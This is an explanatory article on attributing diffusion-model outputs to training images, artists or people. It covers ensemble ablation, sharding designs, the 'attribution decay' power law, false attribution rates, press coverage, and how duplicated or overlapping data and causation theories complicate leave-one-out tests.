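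An auditor can partly correct for these side effects by ablating other units too. Each of those ablations also halves the ensemble and reweights the data, so they provide a noise floor. The disputed unit stands out only if removing it changes the image more than removing most other units does.

Removing two units together is harder. In the example, ablating A and B leaves only component 4, which was not trained on D, so D is removed too. In a 22-component ensemble, two codewords typically share five or six positions. If they share five, ablating both units also removes about 1.8% of all the others, or nearly 900 out of 50,000. An auditor who discovers after training that two units contain copies of the same photograph therefore cannot remove both without losing other units.

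### Image quality

A diffusion ensemble is only worth auditing if it generates reasonable pictures. Picture quality is usually measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares generated and real pictures using the features that an image-recognition network extracts from them. A lower FID is better. In their 2026 study, Dai and Gifford trained 24 single diffusion models on the same datasets as their 24 ensembles. An ensemble's FID was rarely much more than twice, or much less than half, that of the single model trained on the same data, and the ensembles did better relative to the single models when there was more data.

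The 2024 figures show the same trend. The ensemble's FID was worse than the single model's with 256 handwritten digits (6.2 against 4.5) but better with 8,192 (2.0 against 3.7). On the 50,000 pictures of CIFAR-10, the ensemble was slightly worse (5.0 against 4.2).

Ensembles trained on small datasets produced blurrier pictures. For 1,336 faces from artworks, the FID was 9.9 for the ensemble, 7.3 for the single model and 4.3 for one of the ensemble's components. This suggests that averaging causes the blur, although copying could also have lowered the component's score, because the FID was measured against the training set. If averaging does cause blur, dropping half of the components could make a picture sharper or softer regardless of which unit the auditor removes.

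In *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?*, Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026) found less benefit from averaging. When they averaged five diffusion models, each trained on all of CIFAR-10, the denoising loss fell slightly, but the FID was worse, at 4.98 compared with a mean of 4.79 for the individual models. They then trained five models that each missed two of the ten classes. Averaging these gave an FID of 7.13, better than the 9.65 of the individual models but much worse than that of a model trained on all ten classes. They suggest that averaging may favour images that are likely under all the models and neglect those that only some have learned.

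That test was harsher than Dai and Gifford's ensembles, which split the data by individual image, so that each component is trained on about half of every class. It is closer to an ensemble split by artist, where each component is trained on no work by roughly half of the artists.

### The comparison with 385 retrained models

To check ablation against real retraining, Dai and Gifford trained a 16-component ensemble on 384 handwritten digits, treating each picture as its own unit. They also trained 385 single models, one on all the digits and one for each digit left out. All 385 started from the same parameters and used the same batches in the same order, with a black picture replacing the missing digit to keep the batches aligned.

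They then generated 1,024 pictures by each method and made two lists for every picture. One listed the eight training digits closest to it in pixel distance, and the other listed the eight whose removal changed it most. The two lists shared at least one digit for 272 pictures with ablation and 283 with retraining. Random lists would overlap for 159 pictures on average, with a standard deviation of 12. Results on a second dataset were similar, with 296 overlaps for ablation and 306 for retraining.

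Both methods therefore showed a link of about the same strength between resemblance and influence. This is only indirect evidence that they agree, because the ensemble and the single model are different generators and the comparison does not show whether the two methods identified the same digits as influential. In nearly three-quarters of cases, neither method's most influential digits included any of the closest ones, so the methods could often have picked different digits. A stricter test would rebuild the ensemble without a digit and compare its pictures with those of the ablated ensemble.

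Dai and Gifford also made a simpler comparison by removing whole classes, ten in total. They counted how often each class appeared in 5,100 generated pictures before and after its removal. Ablation and retraining reduced the frequencies by comparable amounts. Removing a class is a far larger change than removing one picture, so this result is weak evidence about the method's accuracy for single images.

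### Differential ablation

Ablation avoids retraining, but every counterfactual sample still requires a full run of the sampler, so testing one generated picture against 50,000 units takes 50,000 runs. Dai and Gifford reduce this work with an approximation called differential ablation, which estimates how the picture would change if the components' weights changed slightly.

Let $f_i$ be component $i$, and give it an adjustable weight $c_i$, so that the ensemble's prediction is

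$$(f\cdot c)(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i f_i(x)$$

Setting every weight to 1 gives the full ensemble. Call this list of weights $u$. To ablate a unit with a half-weight codeword, set the weight to 0 for the components that saw it and to 2 for the rest. If $\mathcal{G}(f\cdot c,\varepsilon)$ is the picture generated from noise $\varepsilon$, then

$$\mathcal{G}(f\cdot c,\varepsilon)\approx\mathcal{G}(f\cdot u,\varepsilon)+J\,(c-u),\qquad J=\left.\frac{\partial\,\mathcal{G}(f\cdot v,\varepsilon)}{\partial v}\right|_{v=u}$$

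The matrix $J$ has one column for each component, which shows how every value in the picture would change if that component's weight increased slightly. Computing $J$ takes one pass of automatic differentiation per component, so a 22-component ensemble takes 22 passes. After that, each unit requires only a matrix multiplication. For a half-weight codeword, the entries of $c-u$ are all 1 or −1, so the predicted change is the sum of the columns for the remaining components minus the sum for the removed ones.

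The formula is accurate for small changes in weight, but ablation moves every weight from 1 to either 0 or 2. In 2023, Dai and Gifford found that the formula's predictions correlated with the true counterfactual samples better than those of two simpler approximations. In the test with 384 digits, however, the formula's list of influential digits included some of the closest digits for 838 of the 1,024 pictures, compared with 272 for true ablation. Its rankings can therefore be very different from those of true ablation. The formula may detect a weak signal that dropping half the ensemble obscures. Dai and Gifford warn against treating visual similarity as a measure of accuracy.

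The formula also has a limitation that their papers do not discuss. It always predicts changes of the same size for two units with opposite codewords, whatever the units contain. In the example, units A and F have opposite codewords, so their predicted changes are $J(c-u)$ and $-J(c-u)$. Few units have an exact opposite in a large ensemble with spare codewords, but near-opposites will also get similar scores. Even true ablation has a related problem when two codewords differ in only two positions, because in a 22-component ensemble the two counterfactual generators then share ten of their eleven components.

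This may help explain why, in the 2023 results, the same few training pictures were among the most influential for many different outputs. Reassigning the codewords and training a second ensemble would test whether a picture's influence comes from its content.

### Keeping each image in one shard

A simpler way to limit an image's influence is to train only one component on it. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues developed this approach, known as SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated), in *Machine Unlearning* (2019) for deleting data from a trained system. As *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) explains, each training example belongs to exactly one of several roughly equal parts, or shards. A separate model trains on each shard, adding the data in slices, and the system combines the models' predictions.

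To delete an example, the operator retrains one shard's model from the point just before the slice containing that example was added. Everything else in the shard stays in the training data, so SISA avoids the reweighting that ablation causes. However, every deletion requires some retraining. Bourtoule and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the number of shards grew, especially on complex tasks.

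An auditor could skip the retraining by dropping the whole shard, but that would also remove all the other images in it. With 22 shards, removing one disputed photograph this way would discard about 4.5% of the training set. Overlapping codewords solve this problem.

Golatkar, Achille and colleagues (2023), in *Training Data Protection with Compositional Diffusion Models*, applied sharding to image generators. Their compartmentalised diffusion models use a weighted average:

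$$s(x_t,t)=\sum_i w_i(x_t,t)\,s_i(x_t,t),\qquad w_i(x_t,t)=\frac{\lambda_i\,p_t^{(i)}(x_t)}{\sum_j\lambda_j\,p_t^{(j)}(x_t)}$$

Here $s_i$ is the denoising direction from the model for shard $i$, $\lambda_i$ is that shard's share of the data, and $p_t^{(i)}$ is the probability density of its pictures at noise level $t$. The weight $w_i$ is therefore the probability that the current noisy picture came from shard $i$. If every model were perfect, the formula would match a single model trained on all the data.

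The weights matter because the shards contain different subjects. A plain average of a bird model and a car model produced distorted pictures with elements of both. Across three datasets of pets, birds and cars, a single model had an average FID of 5.93. Splitting the classes between eight shards raised this to 6.54 with the weighted average and 19.20 with a plain one. Diffusion ensembles can use plain averages more safely because their components are trained on overlapping samples of the data.

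One version of this design estimates the weights with a classifier trained on all the shards. Murata and colleagues point out that dropping a shard's model then leaves some of that shard's influence in the classifier. Their own design, published in November 2026, avoids this. It starts from a fixed image generator and trains a small add-on for each source of data, such as an artist's portfolio. It scores each source's relevance to the prompt using only that source's data, and a fixed rule turns the scores into weights.

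Removing a source means deleting its add-on and applying the rule again. This produces exactly the generator that the same procedure would have built without that source, which ablation cannot do. In every removal tested, the pictures were bit-for-bit identical to those from a generator separately assembled from the remaining add-ons.

They tested it with nine synthetic sources, four invented artists and five invented characters. When a prompt called for a particular character in a setting that suited one of the artists, the best version got both the character and the style right in 64% of pictures, compared with 21% for a single add-on trained on all nine sources. This design can also remove any combination of sources, including two near-duplicates in different portfolios. But each source needs its own add-on, which took up 186 megabytes in these tests, so the design suits a few dozen portfolios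 but would be impractical for millions of separate images. The guarantee also doesn't cover anything the original generator learned before the add-ons existed.

### Building the method in before training

All of these designs require decisions before training starts. The developer has to define the units, assign the codewords and keep a record of them. If some of an artist's pictures are unlabelled, they will end up in other units and won't be removed with the rest. Dai and Gifford describe ablation as needing a "bespoke architecture", and in 2023 they estimated that an ensemble could take 10 to 50 times the usual resources to train and run.

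A finished commercial generator usually has a single set of parameters, so an auditor has no components to switch off. An auditor with access to the training data could build a diffusion ensemble from it, but that would be a different generator, and the same prompt and noise might not reproduce the disputed picture. The ensemble's counterfactual samples would show how much it depended on an artist's work, but they would be only indirect evidence about the commercial model. The direct test is still to retrain the commercial model without that work.

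## Does removing one image, person or artist still matter when the training set is large?

In August 2026, Dai and Gifford published a study in which they used diffusion ensembles to remove every training unit in turn, for training sets of very different sizes. One of their ensembles learned from the works of 744 artists. For each picture it generated, they made 744 counterfactual samples, each without one of the artists. The greatest distance between a picture and any of its counterfactual samples is its counterfactual radius:

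$$r(y)=\max_{s}\,d(y,\,y_{-s})$$

The radius is small when no single unit made much difference to the picture, and large when removing at least one unit changed it a lot, although dropping half of the components can sometimes cause a large change by itself. Larger training sets usually contain more units, any of which could produce a large change, so the radius would grow with the training set if nothing else changed. Dai and Gifford found that it shrinks instead, which they call attribution decay.

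### How the radius shrinks

They trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven public collections, including handwritten digits, artworks, pictures of clothing and photographs of celebrities. The unit was a single image in 16 ensembles, all the images of one person in six, and all the works of one artist in two. They generated 25 to 100 pictures from each ensemble and averaged the radii. They measured pixel distance after enlarging every picture to 256 by 256 pixels, and semantic distance by comparing the pictures' OpenCLIP representations.

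The averages roughly followed a power law:

$$\bar r\approx a\,N^{-b}$$

Here $N$ is the number of training images, and $a$ and $b$ are positive constants chosen to fit the data. Every tenfold increase in $N$ divides the average radius by $10^b$. The fit had an $R^2$ of 0.85 for pixel distance, so training set size accounted for 85% of the variation between ensembles in the logarithm of the average radius. For semantic distance the $R^2$ was only 0.59, so training set size predicts less reliably whether removing a unit changes what a picture shows.

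The radius also fell between the smallest and largest training sets for each type of unit. The evidence is weakest for artists because it comes from two ensembles that differ in more than size. One was trained on 1,336 faces in artworks by 744 artists, and the other on 50,000 artworks by 2,108 artists (Dai and Gifford, 2024), so the average artist supplied 0.13% of the first set and 0.05% of the second.

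Subject matter could also explain part of the power law. In the 2024 version of the study, ten of the thirteen training sets with fewer than 5,000 images consisted of digits or clothing. Moving a pen stroke slightly turns black pixels white, so digits can have a large pixel radius regardless of the training set's size. Most of the study's further tests avoid this problem by making comparisons within one collection.

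### Other explanations for the decline

Dai and Gifford tested several rival explanations by changing one condition at a time and comparing a small training set with a large one. The last column gives the probability of a drop at least as large as the one they saw if training set size made no difference.

| Possible explanation | Test | Training images | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation produces the decline | Single models retrained from scratch on digits | 256 and 1,024 | below $10^{-4}$ |
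| Each removal takes a smaller share of a larger set | Digits in 96 random groups at every size | 256 and 8,192 | below $10^{-16}$ |
| Images in small sets get more training passes | Celebrity faces with equal numbers of passes | 10,627 and 162,770 | below $10^{-12}$ (pixel), below 0.002 (semantic) |
| The decline occurs only without text prompts | Celebrity faces generated from prompts | 712 and 162,770 | below $10^{-21}$ |
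| The decline occurs only without class labels | Digits generated by class | 256 and 8,192 | below $10^{-13}$ |

These p-values show that chance is an unlikely explanation. They do not show how large the drops were.

In the first test, Dai and Gifford retrained models instead of using ensembles. They trained one model on a full set of 256 digits and another on a full set of 1,024, and retrained once without each digit, for a total of 1,282 models. The radius was smaller for the larger set, so ablation cannot be the only cause of the decline. But the larger set was only four times the size of the smaller one, and no one has checked the largest ensembles against retraining in the same way.

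Ablation could still exaggerate the decline. Components trained on more data may agree more closely, so that dropping half of them would disturb the picture less, whichever unit the investigator removed. The median distance between the picture and its counterfactual samples offers some indirect evidence. It gives a rough noise floor, because most units probably have little to do with any given picture. Dai and Gifford found that the median also fell with more training data, but that the relation was weaker than for the maximum. This suggests that the disturbance from ablation and the effect of the most influential unit both shrink as the training set grows.

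A single image is a smaller fraction of a larger training set. The test with 96 groups avoided this problem by removing roughly 1% of the set each time, which was about three digit images from the smallest set and about 85 from the largest. However, the groups were random, so each large group had much the same mix of digits as the remaining data. Removing every painting in one style could have a much bigger effect than removing 1% of the paintings at random.

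Dai and Gifford usually gave ensembles from the same collection about the same total amount of training, so models with smaller training sets made more passes over each image. With 10,627 faces instead of 162,770, each face would come up about 15 times as often, and a network may learn more from a picture that is repeated more often. The decline remained when every face got the same number of passes, though the evidence was weaker for semantic distance.

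They also repeated the analysis with two more measures of distance, LPIPS and DINOv2, which compare pictures using the internal features of neural networks. The decline was significant with both. It had been less clear in 2024, when the p-values for a relation between size and radius were 0.02 for LPIPS and 0.06 for DINOv2. The p-value for a fifth measure, the largest difference between matching patches of two pictures, was 0.14, and the 2026 study did not use that measure. A patch measure can detect a change confined to one part of a picture, such as a face in a crowd. The evidence that such local effects also fade is therefore weaker than the evidence about whole pictures.

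### Digits that no removal changed

A radius of exactly zero is almost impossible when pixel values can vary continuously, because any retraining or ablation will shift them slightly. Dai and Gifford therefore trained an ensemble on digits whose pixels were all either black or white. Of the 3,731 digits it generated, 14 (about one in 270) stayed identical whichever unit was removed.

Dai and Gifford had divided 59,984 training digits at random into 190 groups, so each removal took out about 316 digits. Removing a group disrupted the ensemble less than usual, however, because it meant dropping only two of the 20 components instead of half of them. Each component was trained on about a tenth of the data, and there are exactly 190 ways to choose two components out of 20, so each group could have its own pair.

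The test proves that a generator can make a picture that would have been the same if any one of these groups had been left out of training. It also shows that such pictures are rare under this strict definition, even when each pixel can take only two values. The word "often" in the study's title refers to pictures that change very little. How many of them count as unattributable depends on how small a change one ignores, and Dai and Gifford wrote in 2024 that the right threshold depends on context.

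### When the closest training picture is the wrong one

If a single image, person or artist matters less in a large training set, finding the training picture most like an output should be a less reliable way to trace that output's source. The outputs closest to the paintings by Campin and Jones fit this prediction, since removing the artist's works made a large difference only with the smaller training set. The model trained on the larger set had plenty of other landscapes to learn from, as Dai and Gifford had earlier picked out 6,414 landscapes by 946 artists from the collection that included Jones's painting.

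Two examples cannot show how often this happens, so they also estimated a false attribution rate. For each generated picture, they found the closest training picture, removed the unit it belonged to, and checked whether the new output was still closest to that unit. If it was, they counted the original attribution as false, because the ensemble could not have learned the resemblance from a unit it was not trained on.

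Removing any unit disturbs the picture a little, which can change its closest match by accident and make a false attribution look correct. To adjust for this, they also removed a unit chosen at random. Let $p_1$ be the share of pictures whose closest unit stays the same when that unit is removed, and $p_2$ the share whose closest unit stays the same when a random other unit is removed. The false attribution rate is

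$$\mathrm{FAR}=\frac{p_1}{p_2}$$

Suppose an investigator tests 100 pictures. The closest unit stays the same for 60 of them when that unit is removed, and for 75 after a random removal. The false attribution rate is then 0.60/0.75 = 0.8. With 100 pictures, Dai and Gifford's method would give a confidence interval from a little under 0.6 up to 1. With 1,024 pictures and the same proportions, the interval would be about 0.72 to 0.88.

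The formula assumes that accidental disturbances are as likely to change a correct attribution as a false one, which is doubtful. If one training picture is much closer to the output than all the others, the output is more likely to depend on it, and a small disturbance is less likely to make another picture the closest.

Suppose that 50 of 100 attributions are correct and 50 are false. Removing a random unit leaves the closest match unchanged for 45 of the correct attributions and 25 of the false ones, so $p_2$ is 0.70. Removing the attributed unit can leave the match unchanged only if the attribution is false, so $p_1$ is 0.25. The formula therefore estimates the rate of false attributions as 0.36, when it is actually 0.50. If random removals changed the match more often for correct attributions than for false ones, the formula would overestimate the rate.

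The test can also classify a real influence as a false attribution. Suppose removing a landscape changes the colour of the sky in an output, but the new output is still closer to that landscape than to any other training picture. The test counts the attribution as false even though the output depended on the landscape. The rate therefore measures how often the resemblance survives the removal.

Despite these problems, false attribution rates were clearly higher in ensembles trained on more data. To separate the effect of size from that of subject matter, Dai and Gifford also trained two sequences of 62 ensembles, one on digits and one on clothing, and tested 1,024 pictures from each ensemble. The rate rose almost steadily with training set size in both sequences, but at different speeds, so a rate measured on one collection may not apply to another.

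A 2024 analysis by Dai and Gifford suggests the same without assuming independence. For each output, they ranked the units by how much removing each one changed it. In small training sets, the unit containing the picture closest to the output tended to rank high. As the sets grew, that unit's ranks became more evenly spread across outputs, as they would be for a unit chosen at random.

### From 160,000 images to a billion

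Dai and Gifford conclude that attribution to a single unit is "practically impossible on contemporary generative diffusion models", but they didn't experiment on such a model. Their largest training set was about 640 times the size of their smallest. Commercial training sets can contain about a billion images, roughly 6,000 times as many as Dai and Gifford's largest, so their conclusion extends the trend over a much wider range than they measured.

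A 2024 extrapolation of the fitted line to 100 million images gave a pixel radius of about 7. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a difference of 7 could mean changing every colour value by about 4 steps out of 255, or turning a 4-by-4 block of pixels from black to white, and most viewers would notice neither change.

The trend may not continue that far. Dai and Gifford used only two sizes of network in their 2024 ensembles, and trained each in a few hours to a few days on 15 graphics cards. As the training sets grew, these networks had to fit more images with the same number of parameters. Commercial generators are much larger, so they may retain more about each image than the trend predicts.

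The trend is also an average over ordinary outputs. Dai and Gifford acknowledge that a generator trained on vast amounts of data can still produce an attributable picture, such as the one-in-a-million near-copies from commercial-scale models. At 100 pictures each, 24 ensembles would yield at most 2,400 pictures, which at that rate would have about a 1 in 400 chance of including a near-copy. A low average radius is therefore compatible with occasional copying, and an artist who has found a suspicious output needs the radius of that output.

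All of these results concern removing one unit at a time. Dai and Gifford note that if the entire training set were defined as a single unit, every output would be attributable to it. They show that people and artists are too small for reliable attribution in large training sets. Larger groups may still matter, as they did for the classifiers that Ilyas and colleagues trained. Dai and Gifford say that most attribution methods have been tested by removing large groups like these, which explains how the methods can perform well in published tests and still fail to identify an individual source.

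They also propose using the radius to select outputs. A company could generate pictures until one had a small enough radius, and release only that one. This would require a generator built for ablation and a full set of counterfactual samples for every candidate picture. It would guarantee only that no single unit mattered much, so a picture copied from a painting could still pass if the painting appeared in two different units of the training data.

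### How the press reported the study

The study's title includes the word "often", as does the headline of MIT's press release, *When AI art has no author* (2026). Some reports were less careful, including Gizmodo's *Artists Want to Prove Their Work Was Stolen by AI*, which called it impossible to draw a causal link between a generated image and a particular artwork or artist. It also said that an output that looks exactly like an artist's work would remain the same without that work in the training data. The Campin example and the study's warning about near-copies both contradict this as a general rule. The study's own discussion does say "practically impossible", though, so journalists did not invent the word.

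Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) reported that most images from generators trained on large datasets are untraceable. Supporting a claim about most images would require a threshold for the radius and a representative sample of outputs from commercial generators. Semafor also suggested that a generator might still produce something like a Picasso if all of Picasso's work were removed from its training data. Computerworld, quoted by MIT News, similarly claimed that a model could still reproduce a removed "image or style".

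Dai and Gifford examined whether particular outputs changed when they removed an artist's works, but did not test whether an ensemble without those works could still imitate the artist. Their text-prompted ensembles generated only celebrity faces. An output that stays the same after an artist's removal may never have looked like that artist's work.

*Nature Communications* published a peer review file with the study, but no research group appears to have published a formal reply or replication, and the responses so far have been commentary. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told MIT that the study gives reason to think attribution will fail for "interesting models", and that courts will need other ways to assess copying. Dai and Gifford have made their distance measurements public, so others could refit the power law separately for each collection.

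The most detailed criticism comes from Paul Melcher, an image-licensing consultant, in Kaptur's *Can AI images be traced back to their sources*. Melcher objects to a claim in some of the coverage that a generator could still produce the *Mona Lisa* after the painting was removed from its training data. Melcher argues that a recognisable *Mona Lisa* must come from information in the training data, and that ablation removes one file but leaves reproductions and descriptions of the painting. This is a fair objection to the press reports, but in eight of the study's 24 ensembles, each removal covered all the images of one person or all the works of one artist.

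Melcher goes too far in writing that, with tens of thousands of training images, the closest match is "almost never the actual cause" of an output, and in advising artists to stop relying on resemblance in legal disputes. The false attribution rate comes from ordinary outputs, most of which are probably not close copies of anything, and it can count partial influences as false. It is therefore weak evidence about an output that is nearly identical to one particular photograph.

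Dai was more cautious in an interview for Yavuz's *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find* (2026). Asked whether a generator trained without any of David Hockney's paintings could still make something like his *A Bigger Splash*, Dai called such cases speculative, but said it could if traces of the painting remained in the training data. Parodies of it, or photographs with it in the background, might be enough. Dai also said that if every artist refused to take part and all artwork had to be removed from the training data, "obviously the model wouldn't exist".

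## Why can removing an image show nothing when the training data overlap?

The traces of *A Bigger Splash* that Dai described are an example of data overlap, where several training images contain the same information. Overlap weakens any test that removes only one piece of the training data. Exact copies show the problem most clearly.

### Identical copies

Suppose a training set contains $k$ identical copies of a poster, and the generator reproduces the poster if and only if at least one copy is in the set. Let the output be 1 if the poster appears and 0 if it doesn't. When an auditor removes one copy and retrains, the other $k-1$ copies remain. The leave-one-out effect of each copy is therefore 0 whenever $k$ is 2 or more, even though removing every copy changes the output from 1 to 0.

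The subsampled estimator does a little better. If each of the $k$ copies enters a random subset with probability $q$, adding one copy matters only when all the others are missing, so its expected effect is $(1-q)^{k-1}$. The Shapley value averages this effect over all $q$ from 0 to 1, which gives $1/k$.

| Copies | Leave-one-out | Random subsets, $q=0.7$ | Random subsets, $q=0.5$ | Shapley value | Removing all copies |
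|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.008 | 0.06 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.00002 | 0.002 | 0.1 | 1 |

With five copies and $q = 0.7$, the estimate depends on the few models trained on none of them. The chance that a subset misses all five is $0.3^5$, or about 1 in 400, so only about five models out of 2,000 would fail to reproduce the poster. With 100 models, there is a 78% chance that all of them were trained on at least one copy, in which case the estimated effect of each copy is exactly zero.

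Smaller training subsets are more likely to leave out every copy of an image. Ilyas and colleagues found that datamodels fitted to smaller subsets better predicted the effects of removing large groups, while those fitted to larger subsets worked better for small groups. But using smaller subsets helps only up to a point. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out that the share of subsets that miss a whole group falls geometrically with the group's size, so the number of models needed grows exponentially.

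*When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (Bai and Zhi, 2026) proves that the same pattern holds in a simplified model of learning. For any group of two or more interchangeable training points, leave-one-out gives each point a value of 0, while the Shapley value divides the group's value equally among them.

*An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) favours the Shapley value because two copyright owners with nearly identical data would both get leave-one-out scores close to zero. But the Shapley value still depends on the choice of training unit. Suppose one owner holds four of five copies of an image and another holds the fifth. Their shares are 0.8 and 0.2 if each copy is a unit, but 0.5 each if each owner is a unit.

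### When one copy is not enough

Duplicates make memorisation more likely, so a generator may need several copies before it can reproduce a picture. Suppose it needs at least $r$ of the $k$ copies. Adding one copy to a random subset then matters only if exactly $r-1$ of the others are present, and the expected effect is

$$\binom{k-1}{r-1}\,q^{\,r-1}(1-q)^{k-r}$$

For five copies, the results are:

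| Copies needed | Leave-one-out | Random subsets, $q=0.7$ | Shapley value | Fewest copies whose removal changes the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.2 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.2 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.2 | 1 |

Scores from random subsets rank the last two rows in the wrong order for anyone interested in the full training set. A copy scores higher when the generator needs four of the five copies than when it needs all five, but removing one copy from the full set has an effect only when the generator needs all five. The Shapley value is the same in every row, so an auditor cannot use it to work out how many copies to remove.

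An image generator may need hundreds of training images of a person or art style before it can imitate them. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) estimated this threshold for Stable Diffusion. Instead of retraining the model, they compared people and styles that had different numbers of images in the training data. They generated 1,000 pictures for each person or style and scored how closely the pictures resembled the training images. They took the threshold to be the number of training images at which the scores jumped, which was between 200 and 600, depending on the model and the subject.

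By one count, the training data contain about 213,000 images in Van Gogh's style. If the estimated threshold for imitating a style is right, an auditor could remove 99% of them, retrain, and still get imitations of Van Gogh from the 2,130 that remain. But the estimate assumes that every image contributes equally and that styles with different numbers of images are otherwise comparable. It also counts only images whose captions mention the person or style, so it may miss unlabelled copies and parodies.

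### Overdetermined causes

Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined when more than one set of conditions was enough to produce it. In the standard example, lightning strikes a dry forest just as an arsonist drops a match, and either would have burned the forest down. Removing only one of them would not have saved the forest, so by a simple counterfactual test, neither was a cause.

Lawyers call this the but-for test, and it is the usual test of factual causation in Anglo-American law. Courts depart from it when causes overlap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, they impose liability when each of several culpable acts would have been enough to cause the harm, and also when any two of three factors would have been enough. Leave-one-out retraining is also a but-for test, so when training data overlap, it can misleadingly suggest that an image did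 not contribute to the output.

The legal scholar Richard Wright developed an alternative called the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". According to *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020), a condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome and would not have been sufficient without it. If one copy of the poster is enough, the set for any given copy contains just that copy and everything else training requires. If the generator needs three copies, the set also contains any two others. Every copy therefore counts as a cause in every row of the table above. An unrelated photograph does not, because any set sufficient with it is also sufficient without it.

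In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) objects that the NESS test does not define "sufficient". In one of Wright's own examples, Pamela drinks poisoned tea, and then David shoots her dead before the poison takes effect. The poison seems to have been sufficient for her death, but it did not cause it. Something similar could happen if a network is trained on each image once and has already learned the poster by the time the second copy arrives. The gradient from the second copy will be close to zero, so that copy contributes almost nothing, even though it would have been enough by itself.

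The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a more formal account of causation in 2001. They describe a situation as a set of variables linked by equations, and can change some variables before applying the but-for test to another. If four of the five copies of the poster are removed, the output depends on the remaining one, so each copy counts as a cause. Further conditions exclude backups that never took effect, such as the poison.

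*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) lets other variables be held fixed only at their actual values. The other copies were in the training set, so no single copy is a cause under this stricter definition. If the generator needs only one copy, all five together are the cause, and each copy is part of it. If it needs three, any three of the five form a cause, because removing them leaves only two.

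Halpern and Hana Chockler also defined a degree of responsibility, $1/(N+1)$, where $N$ is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the factor. When a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, each voter's responsibility is 1/6, since five others would have to switch before any one vote decided the result. After a 6–5 win, each of the winner's voters has a responsibility of 1. For the poster, responsibility is 1 divided by the number in the last column of the table. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) gets the equivalent result for the forest fire under the stricter definition, where the lightning and the arsonist each have a responsibility of 1/2. Unlike Shapley values, these numbers need not add up to 1. If the generator needs three of five copies, each copy has a responsibility of 1/3, and the total is 5/3.

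Whether something counts as a cause also depends on which variables the equations include. Halpern shows that if they include variables for how the fire started, or how intense it was, the lightning and the match each count as a cause even under the stricter definition. An auditor must similarly choose what to measure. Removing one copy may not stop the poster from appearing, but it could still make the reproduction less sharp or less likely.

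### Near-copies and derivatives

Software can easily find identical files, but near-copies, such as crops, scans and resized versions, are harder to find because the auditor has to decide how similar two images must be to count as copies. Removing one near-copy and leaving the rest shows only the effect of what the others lack. In the simplified learners that Bai and Zhi analyse, an image adds value only through the part of its features that the other images cannot supply. If two versions of a poster differ only by a watermark, removing the watermarked one might make the watermark disappear from the output and change nothing else.

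Derivatives are new images that contain part of an older one, such as the parodies that Dai mentioned to Yavuz. A search for similar images may miss them, and a list of Hockney's works would not usually include them. *Inventing art styles with no artistic training data* (2023) warns that AI-generated pictures can also carry over human artists' styles from the data used to train the generator. A developer who removes an artist's works but keeps AI imitations of them may therefore leave the style in the training set.

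### Patterns shared by thousands of images

Ordinary photographs can overlap even when none is copied from another. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations*, filtered duplicates out of a collection of celebrity photographs and divided the rest into separate training sets. They trained one diffusion model on each set and generated faces from the same noise. With up to 100 photographs per set, the models reproduced their training images, so their outputs showed different faces. With 1,000, the outputs still resembled training images but were distorted in places. With 100,000, the two models generated nearly identical faces that did not resemble images in either training set.

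Replacing all 100,000 photographs barely changed the generated face, so probably no single one of them was necessary to produce it. However, the replacements were also photographs of celebrities, and some may have shown the same people. The experiment does not show what would happen if the training data contained no faces of a certain kind.

The account of seed consistency by Wang and colleagues applies here too. The simplest denoiser they study estimates the clean image from a noisy image $x$ using the formula

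$$D(x)=\mu+\Sigma\,(\Sigma+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average training image, $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which describes how pixel values vary together, $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance, and $I$ is the identity matrix. In any direction where the training images have variance $\lambda$, the formula keeps a fraction $\lambda/(\lambda+\sigma^2)$ of the noisy image's deviation from the average and discards the rest as noise. A training image can affect the result only through $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, which are almost the same for two large random samples of faces.

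Wang and colleagues tested this with two network designs, each trained on two separate sets of 30,000 faces. Given the same noise, models trained on different sets generated images that were closer to each other than to their nearest training images. Outputs closer to the formula's prediction tended to agree more between sets, but the correlation was only 0.24, so the formula is a poor guide to which outputs agree best.

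For the simple denoiser, the theory also predicts where separately trained models will disagree. Once the training sets are large, the variance of the denoiser's estimate between sets shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of images. Along a direction in which the images have variance $\lambda$, the estimate's variance is proportional to $\lambda/(\lambda+\kappa)^2$, where $\kappa$ is the noise variance adjusted upwards for the limited amount of data. This is largest when $\lambda=\kappa$, so models disagree mostly about the broad outline of a face when there is a lot of noise and about fine detail when there is little. Fine detail also takes more images to learn.

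Pavlova and Wei (2025), in *Diffusion models under low-noise regime*, found larger differences between models at low noise. They trained models on separate sets of 100,000 celebrity photographs, added varying amounts of noise to 200 images, and compared the directions in which the models would move each image to remove the noise. The directions were very similar at high noise, but their cosine similarity fell to 0.55 at the lowest noise level. The finished images still looked alike.

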